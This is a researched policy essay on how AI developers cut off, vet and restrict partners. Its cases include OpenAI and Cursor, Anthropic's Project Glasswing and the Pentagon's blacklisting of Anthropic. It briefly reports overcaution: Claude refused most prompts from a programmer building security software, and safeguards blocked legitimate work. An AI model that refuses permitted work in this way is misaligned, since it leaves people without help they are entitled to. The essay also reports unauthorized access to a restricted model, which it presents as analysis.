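Cursor had a new owner, and OpenAI was judging that owner by what the owner's other companies had done. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule or harming anyone, and Cursor had not put the model to a new use.

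OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. When 12 November arrived, it extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the editor Grok Build that week. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) adds that the deal will give more developers and businesses access to Astra.

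### Whether OpenAI was protecting the public or its business

A developer that can cut off partners for safety reasons can also use safety as a pretext for cutting off competitors. Cursor is a good test of this objection because OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and some programmers who wanted Astra might have switched to it. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were also feuding. *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (Reuters, 2026) described the decision as an escalation of their rivalry, which had led to a trial earlier that year over Musk's $150 billion lawsuit. Musk lost. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he responded to the cut-off by repeating his complaint that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had exploited a non-profit. That complaint attacks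 OpenAI's motives but does not answer the charge that Musk's companies had broken contracts.

The rule against distillation serves both safety and business. OpenAI argues that training another model on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The concern is reasonable, because a second model could learn programming skills from an OpenAI model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, without learning to refuse. But OpenAI's ban covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for its own. A company whose model does not compete may train on OpenAI's outputs even if it has no safeguards, while a competitor may not, however good its safeguards are. In the May 2025 agreement, the ban was simply on developing competing models. A rule designed only for safety would depend on how dangerous the new model was, regardless of whether it competed with OpenAI's.

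Constantin reports that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the cut-off by supplying their own API keys and paying standard prices. OpenAI's models would therefore have kept running inside a SpaceX product. This plan makes more sense if OpenAI was worried about its contract with SpaceX than if it thought the editor itself was dangerous, because each programmer would have had a separate account, which OpenAI could close if it found a violation.

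In OpenAI's favour, it had specific grounds for distrust, including an admission under oath. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, whereas a company that mainly wanted to damage Cursor would have had reason to leave sooner. It also came back once it had stronger protections, as one would expect if its concerns were genuine. But a company using the threat to get a better commercial deal would have behaved in much the same way. In its post, OpenAI credited the agreement to "important technical progress" by both teams but did not explain what had changed. If it published the new protections, outsiders could judge whether they dealt with the risk it had described in August.

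Anthropic also forbids customers to train models on its outputs without permission, but after OpenAI's announcement it said it would add computing capacity to support Claude in Cursor. Either Anthropic considered the risk smaller or manageable, or it was willing to accept it in return for the business.

A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic had sharply reduced its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it received less than five days' notice. At a TechCrunch conference, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave two reasons, neither related to safety. He said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

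Anthropic's candour shows that developers can stop supplying a competitor's product without a safety argument, so taking away their power to intervene for safety would not have protected Windsurf. But in both cases a rival was taking over a partner, which gave the developer the same commercial motive, and in 2026 OpenAI presented its decision as a matter of trust and accountability. Safety probably played some part, though the evidence suggests that OpenAI would have been much less concerned about a buyer that did not compete with it and had no history of breaking its terms.

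Competition can also limit the damage from a cut-off. Cursor already offered Claude, as well as Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed. As with Tesla, the partner had a replacement. That protects customers from an unfair cut-off, but it also lets a reckless partner escape the effects of a justified one.

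### What notice, reasons and an appeal would change

Advance notice would have been useless for the bear and the rifle, because every extra day would have left children talking to the toy or an armed machine under a model's control. For Cursor, the 76 days between the announcement and the planned cut-off gave programmers time to test other models and the companies time to negotiate. A sensible rule would therefore tie the length of notice to the danger of waiting. A developer that can wait two and a half months is not dealing with an emergency, and should have time to explain its evidence and consider a less drastic step.

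Cursor's notice came from a contract it had negotiated. Smaller partners have to rely on standard terms, and the law may not help them. Constantin points out that the EU's rules on switching between cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave, not those whose provider cuts them off.

Giving reasons for a cut-off takes little effort and would make a pretext easier to spot. A useful statement would include the rule, the evidence and what the partner must do to regain access. For FoloToy, that might mean showing that the bear now refuses the questions PIRG asked. Parents could then judge whether the returning toy was any safer. OpenAI did publish its reasons for leaving Cursor, so outsiders can debate them. But it did not say what would restore its confidence, so SpaceX could not show publicly that it had met the conditions. Developers have reason to keep some details private,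 since a full account of how they detected a breach could help the next offender hide one.

An appeal to the same developer can correct an honest mistake, such as a filter flagging a crime novelist as a criminal. It helps much less against a commercial motive, because the company that made the decision also judges the complaint. OpenAI's standard agreement sends disputes to independent, binding arbitration, but only after an attempt to settle them informally that can last 60 days. That is too slow for a small company whose only product has stopped working. A faster arrangement would let the developer suspend access immediately when people are in danger, but have an outside reviewer examine the evidence within days if the partner competes with the developer or has many customers who depend on its product. The reviewer would need to see the developer's evidence in confidence. The suspension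 could stay in force during the review, so a partner could not use an appeal to keep a dangerous product running.

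## Vetting partners before they get access: Project Glasswing and other restricted releases

A developer can avoid some disputes over cutting off partners by vetting them before they build anything on its model. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. OpenAI vets customers for its strongest cybersecurity models, and Microsoft does so for a few sensitive services, such as one that imitates a person's voice. All three companies ask applicants what they plan to do, but they differ in what they expect of a customer whose plans later change.

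### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming makes it good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic therefore launched Project Glasswing to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar models.

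Anthropic admitted 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, for which Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of these organisations' software could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

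A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but its classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Users now needed vetting only for the most dangerous work. Anthropic had deliberately made the safeguards broad, so they also blocked some legitimate security work, which gave more firms a reason to seek approval.

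In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that selected organisations regained access to Mythos only after the government agreed.

In October, Anthropic began letting any security team apply for access to Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access covers simulated attacks that the target has authorised, and Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

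OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue removes the filters around a general-purpose model, while Red adds models trained for cybersecurity. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. The general model completed 2% of these requests with Blue access, and the specialised model completed 95% with Red access. If OpenAI gives Red access to the wrong customer, the model's refusals will offer hardly any protection.

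Microsoft is less strict about ordinary models, which most customers of Azure, its cloud service, can use without registering. Customers need approval to use models that Microsoft has designated as sensitive, to turn off the safety filters, or to change how Microsoft monitors for abuse. Microsoft's *Limited Access* sets stricter terms for custom neural voice, which creates a synthetic copy of someone's voice. Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team can apply, and they may use the service only for purposes Microsoft has approved.

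### What the checks can establish

Identity is the easiest thing to check. According to its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. It prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public register, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. These checks make it harder to pose as a bank's security team, but they reveal little about what the real team will do with the model.

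Ownership matters because an owner can redirect a partner's work. OpenAI's dispute over Cursor began when the editor changed owners. Anthropic's checklist does not include a list of owners, though a company register may show some of them. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic said it also considers whether anyone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.

Anthropic relies heavily on applicants' own descriptions of their intended use, but it asks for supporting evidence. A company's in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to find weaknesses, can show professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This evidence shows competence better than it shows good intentions. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly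 serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on the model's capabilities or repurpose them.

Applicants also have to attest to their security controls. Anthropic enforces some of these by blocking access. A workspace in its developer console stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if a red team exceeds its limit of 75 users, the whole organisation loses its special access until the team is back under the limit. For other controls, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the applicant's word.

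Finally, the developer can require partners to name specific people, so it knows whom to ask if something looks wrong later. An in-house red team gives Anthropic its leader's name, and a firm that wants to serve customers needs a company officer to sign off.

The warehouse partner would probably have passed all of these checks, even if it had listed its forklift plans on the form. The checks are designed mainly to keep out dishonest or careless users, and the partner was an honest company with a dangerous idea. A developer vetting that idea would need to ask which machines the model can move, who works near them, and what stops a forklift if the model fails. It would also want the name of someone with the authority to stop the whole system.

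### When the use changes after approval

Repurposing usually happens after approval, and the programmes deal with it differently.

| Programme | What approval covers | What happens if the use changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme | Defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff | The customer must report material changes to its application |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security work on the organisation's own systems | Each service or product for customers needs new approval, but the guide sets no general duty to report changes in internal work |
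| Microsoft's custom neural voice | The uses approved at registration | Any other use is outside the approval |
| Most AI models that Microsoft sells on Azure | Any use that the terms allow | The customer does not have to register the new use |

The clearest duty to give notice is in OpenAI's August 2026 terms for the programme that the application form still called by its earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber. A customer commits a material breach of contract if it fails to report that its information is out of date. It must also tell OpenAI immediately if it learns or reasonably suspects that someone is using the access for an unapproved purpose. Similar terms would have obliged the warehouse partner to report the forklifts, and OpenAI could have acted on a failure to report without waiting for an accident. But the partner would have had to recognise the change as material. A company that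 lets the model first suggest routes, then send them to drivers, and finally steer the forklifts may never notice that its use of the model has changed from scheduling to driving.

Anthropic's rule is easier to apply because it depends on who benefits from the work. A security firm with approval to test its own network must apply again before it tests a client's, and must apply separately for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. However, the rule would not require a company to reapply if it let the model act with much less supervision on its own systems. A company can also add staff without reapplying, though in the two higher tiers they must belong to the team named in the application.

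For general-purpose models, Microsoft has moved away from approving each use. In an older page, *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, it told customers to submit any further use they wanted to add after joining. Under that rule, the warehouse partner would have had to submit its forklift plan. OpenAI also stopped registering applications in 2022. With so many businesses building on these models, reviewing every new feature was probably impractical. A narrower duty that exempted most product updates would be more manageable. Partners would report only when they let a model control equipment or spend money, remove a human check, or bring the model into a place where its mistakes could injure someone.

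Banks face a similar problem, since a customer can open an account for one purpose and use it for another. Under the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, a bank has to establish who its customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what the account is for. It must then keep this information up to date and check transactions against it. If a bakery's account starts receiving large transfers from abroad, the bank should find out why, even if the bakery hasn't reported a change.

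AI developers could adopt two practices from this. They could compare what a customer does with what it said it would do. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Developers could also review riskier customers more often, which would help even where they cannot see the traffic. Microsoft reserves the right to ask voice customers to verify their information again, but sets no timetable. A developer might require yearly renewal of approval for a partner that uses its AI to control forklifts, but not for one that uses it to draft schedules.

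The comparison has limits. Banks make these checks because the law requires them to, and regulators can punish those that don't. Payments, which show an amount and a recipient, are also easier to interpret than requests to a model.

### How well vetting works

By early June, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had evidently chosen organisations that could use the model well, but this does not show that it could stop others from getting access.

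Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release, and had used it regularly in the two weeks since. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to the technology news site The Next Web, Anthropic was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems and had no evidence that it extended beyond them.

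The failure therefore did not come from choosing the wrong Glasswing member. But vetting an organisation does not cover everyone who works with it, so a developer also has to control access for its own contractors and its partners' contractors. The October rules on named teams, user limits and background checks address this weakness, though it is too early to know how well they work.

Reviewing the intended use can stop a bad project when the applicant is open about it. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that Microsoft refused a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in its body-worn and dashboard cameras, calling the use "premature". An applicant that hides its plans is harder to stop, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI also uses other safeguards. If developers published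 how many approved customers they later removed for misuse, outsiders could judge how much the vetting helps.

### Small firms, foreign firms and favourites

Vetting is harder for small firms than for large ones. To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration, proof of recent work, background checks and company-controlled devices. A two-person start-up may lose a contract while it assembles all this, and Anthropic says reviews are taking longer than its two-week target.

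The best reply is that a firm can benefit from a powerful model without having free use of it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when people receive only a finished result, such as a fix for a flaw, and cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic is building Mythos into security tools that work this way, and has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Individuals can also apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reports that OpenAI was opening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These measures should satisfy most defenders, but not a start-up that wants to sell a product its customers can prompt freely, since Anthropic does not yet accept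 applications for such products. Microsoft's requirement that customers have an account team is harder to defend, because a small customer may be as trustworthy as a large one.

Excluding applicants by country raises a different problem, because they cannot change the laws where they operate. Anthropic reasonably considers the legal environment, since a government may be able to seize even a well-intentioned company's access. But the US government can also intervene, as it did in June, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that access to Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations after the government approved. Many hospitals and water companies in other countries run the same software and face the same attackers. Some banks have similarly dropped whole countries or types of customer to avoid the cost of checking them, though the Financial Action Task Force tells banks to assess risk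 case by case. AI developers could do the same, and offer finished software fixes to organisations that they cannot safely give the model to.

The charge of favouritism is strongest for the early months of Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective release also let the developers make money from models they considered dangerous. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that members could not share their findings outside the programme until May. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped this restriction under pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that it put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* observed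 that a few dozen organisations still had a head start after the change.

In Anthropic's defence, repairing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it, including competitors of the company that found the flaw. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and designing a fair application process first would have used up much of that head start. This justifies choosing the first members by hand, but not continuing to do so. The October programme is fairer because it publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Still, Anthropic makes the decisions, and it sells a security product that may compete with some applicants' products. An outside reviewer would be as useful here as in disputes over cut-offs.

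### Resellers and platforms in between

Vetting is harder when a customer gets the model through another company. The developer may never deal with the person using it, and each company may assume that another has checked them. Legitimate users can also be left with no way to get approved. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a programmer building security software complained that Claude was refusing most prompts. Anthropic had sent the programmer to Cursor for approval, but Cursor did not yet offer it.

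One solution is for the developer to check the final customer itself. A platform can now give its customers a link to Anthropic's application, and Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes how an organisation can get approval for a particular group of its staff. Customers lose some privacy, because Cursor cannot honour zero data retention for these requests. Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through a reseller also require them to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the model. Anthropic can therefore ask whether their use has changed, but they do not have to report a change unless asked.

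The alternative is to vet only the company in the middle and give its customers no access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that approved security firms may use its models on behalf of clients but may not pass the access on to them. Anthropic has the same rule for managed services, in which the firm's staff review the results before a client sees them. Banks use both approaches. When one bank lets another's customers use its accounts directly, it has to satisfy itself that the other bank has checked those customers and can supply the details on request.

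Keeping clients away from the model makes it much harder for them to repurpose it. But in the warehouse example, the partner connected the model to the forklifts, and its client, the warehouse operator, never changed the software. The developer would therefore have needed to keep checking the partner.

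## Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon: usage limits the developer could not check

The US Department of War used Claude through Palantir, a data-analysis company and defence contractor. Anthropic's usage policy bound the department, but Anthropic never saw the department's work. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision under different laws, one for Anthropic and the other for the department.

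### Supply through a contractor

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Anthropic's partner Palantir, which built the model into software for its government customers, including the Pentagon. The government gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

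Anthropic loosened its usage policy for this work. By January 2026, the version that covered the department allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting an AI system select and attack people without a human decision.

Both bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, read a safeguard's risk scores or shut the model down. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement. The department and outside cloud companies would then have tested it with prompts resembling real tasks before the department approved it. Anthropic would probably have learned of a breach only if the department, Palantir, a whistle-blower or a journalist revealed it.

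### The conversation about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted as evidence, the operation was the Maduro raid and the contractor was Palantir. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the conversation meant.

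The department's account comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote that the company had questioned a use that its existing terms clearly allowed, during active military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the later appeals court opinion, the episode made Michael doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

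Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. The department does not dispute that he said this before it took action against Anthropic. Amodei also said publicly in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

Both accounts leave out what the executive was worried about. The district court could not tell from the record whether the concern was Claude's ability to do the job, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. The reports that Anthropic submitted make it hard to believe that the company had no concerns. But Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Even on the department's account, the company had only asked a question, the mildest step available to a developer.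 It asked a contractor, so the department heard about the question second-hand, which may have made it seem more hostile than it was.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The contract dispute began before the raid. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft wording. The court described the negotiations as consistently respectful.

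Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed that Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It justified the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI had made possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It also thought that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

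On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

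Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would mark it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he said some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and others were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

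### The blacklisting

President Trump responded 73 minutes before the deadline with a social media post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Some agencies, including the Department of War, were given six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

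The department prepared its written justification afterwards, and its entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office this responsibility, but he was also the official negotiating with Anthropic.

The department issued one designation under section 3252, a defence procurement provision from 2010, and another under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it received the formal determination under the 2018 law on 19 March, 16 days after the date on the document. By then it had sued in two courts.

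Other officials did not act as if they considered Anthropic dangerous. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

Keeping two contract clauses could have cost Anthropic several billion dollars. The company estimated that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by that much if they stayed in force. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

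### Why the department saw a question as a threat

A developer that runs the model itself can often check its own records before contacting a partner. Anthropic had no such records, so it had to ask, and the department took the question as a sign that Anthropic might withdraw. A developer that can see less of how its model is used depends more on asking questions, which makes a suspicious customer more likely to wonder why it is asking.

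Part of the department's fear came from a technical mistake. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the department offered nothing to contradict it. The department's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

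The rest of the fear was more reasonable, because a company that dislikes how a customer uses its model can refuse to renew the contract, withhold the next version or press its partner to stop. Military planners need to know that a tool will still be available next month. But the department could have dealt with this risk by asking for a guaranteed notice period.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, the proposal was a bad one, because an executive on the phone during an attack would know far less than the commander and have only minutes to decide. A fixed ban is easier to plan around, and the two sides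 can agree on any exceptions in advance.

A better contract could have made it safer for Anthropic to ask whether the department was respecting the limits. It could have named an official to confirm this regularly. A reviewer with a security clearance, perhaps from the department's inspector general, could have read the risk scores and told Anthropic only whether the limits had been breached. These checks would have given Anthropic some assurance without showing it any classified prompts. The contract could also have guaranteed that questions would not interrupt service and that Anthropic would give six months' notice before ending supply. These terms would not have settled the main dispute, because the department objected to the limits themselves as well as to questions about them.

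This case was unusual because the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic across the US government. Microsoft also restricted a military customer, an Israeli intelligence unit, but that unit had no such power. If the developer in the warehouse case had asked about the forklifts, its partner could at worst have taken its business elsewhere.

### Two courts, two laws

Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks but not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and Anthropic differed from other vendors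 only in that the department did not trust it.

Lin set aside the designation under section 3252 and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she did not require the department to do business with Anthropic, and stressed that it could choose another supplier.

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) reviewed the designation under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the same three judges ruled 2–1 for the department.

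Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law much more broadly than Lin had read section 3252. In his view, it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, as the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he also took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

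The majority answered Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch by arguing that the department cannot rely forever on models "trapped in amber" and will eventually need replacements. Anthropic decides how to train those, so it will keep some influence even if it can never access the installed copy.

This accurately describes how a developer can influence a customer on a closed network. Withholding an upgrade, or training the next version to refuse certain tasks, may eventually matter as much as an off switch. But this influence works slowly, and the department can test a new version and reject it. Its testers could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, but they could miss one in another company's model too. The majority's reasoning could therefore apply to nearly every developer, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

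Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in the law beside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She said it should not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

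| Issue | District court, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by anyone that could deny a product's function, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the department needed to act quickly |
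| Whether the department should have tried milder measures | Yes, and there was no sign that it had considered any | No, it could make a clean break without examining every use |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts' statements about the department's motives are harder to reconcile, since both considered largely the same events.

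The record supports both explanations to some extent. The department had demanded the contract term for months and acted once Anthropic refused it. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals judges had already called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the determination. But Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk, and Hegseth attacked the company's arrogance and ideology in his announcement. The refusal explains why the department wanted a different supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, an order that the government's own lawyers conceded had no basis in law. Lin's case covered that order, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing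 only the narrower exclusion. Retaliation therefore seems to explain the broadest measures better than it explains the loss of the department's business.

The September ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the designation prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. They may still use the models in other work because Lin blocked the wider ban.

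On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among the request's supporters. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, had backed it earlier in the case in a personal capacity.

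The court had not announced by 20 November whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but they suggest that the September ruling may not be final. The government's appeal against Lin's earlier temporary order, in a different appeals court, had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

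### OpenAI's different bargain

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose, but it supplies its models only through the cloud and involves its own engineers, who have security clearances. It therefore has a closer connection to the system than Anthropic did, though its contract gives the department more freedom than Anthropic's, which kept two prohibitions that Anthropic had no way to check.

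Having engineers work alongside a customer could solve part of Anthropic's problem, because they can learn how the customer uses a model without sending an awkward question through a contractor. If they see Claude's rival misidentify a vehicle, they can explain the weakness to the people who rely on that model. Supplying the model only through the cloud also keeps it out of weapons that have to work without a connection.

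However, a model in the cloud could still select targets for a weapon that stays connected. If OpenAI's engineers saw a lawful but unreliable use, they would have little basis for stopping it, because the agreement allows any lawful purpose. They could advise against it, but secrecy rules would probably prevent them from warning the public, or even most of their colleagues.

In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei used the term "safety theater" for the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. He had just lost the department's business to a rival, so his opinion is not independent. But outsiders would find it hard to prove him wrong, because they cannot watch the engineers at work or test the safeguards on a classified system.

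The agreement also casts doubt on the department's stated fear of losing a model in the middle of an operation. OpenAI may be able to interrupt its service, depending on who operates the servers, whereas Anthropic could not. The department evidently accepted the risk of interruption, so it seems to have cared more about whether a company might object than whether it had technical control.

### Who should set military limits

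Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) contains a more careful version of this objection, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

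Limits set by a company raise a serious concern about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut its funding, but the public cannot vote out Anthropic's management. A company can also change its limits when its leaders or investors change. If every important supplier wrote its own rules of war, what soldiers could do might depend on which company's software their vehicle used.

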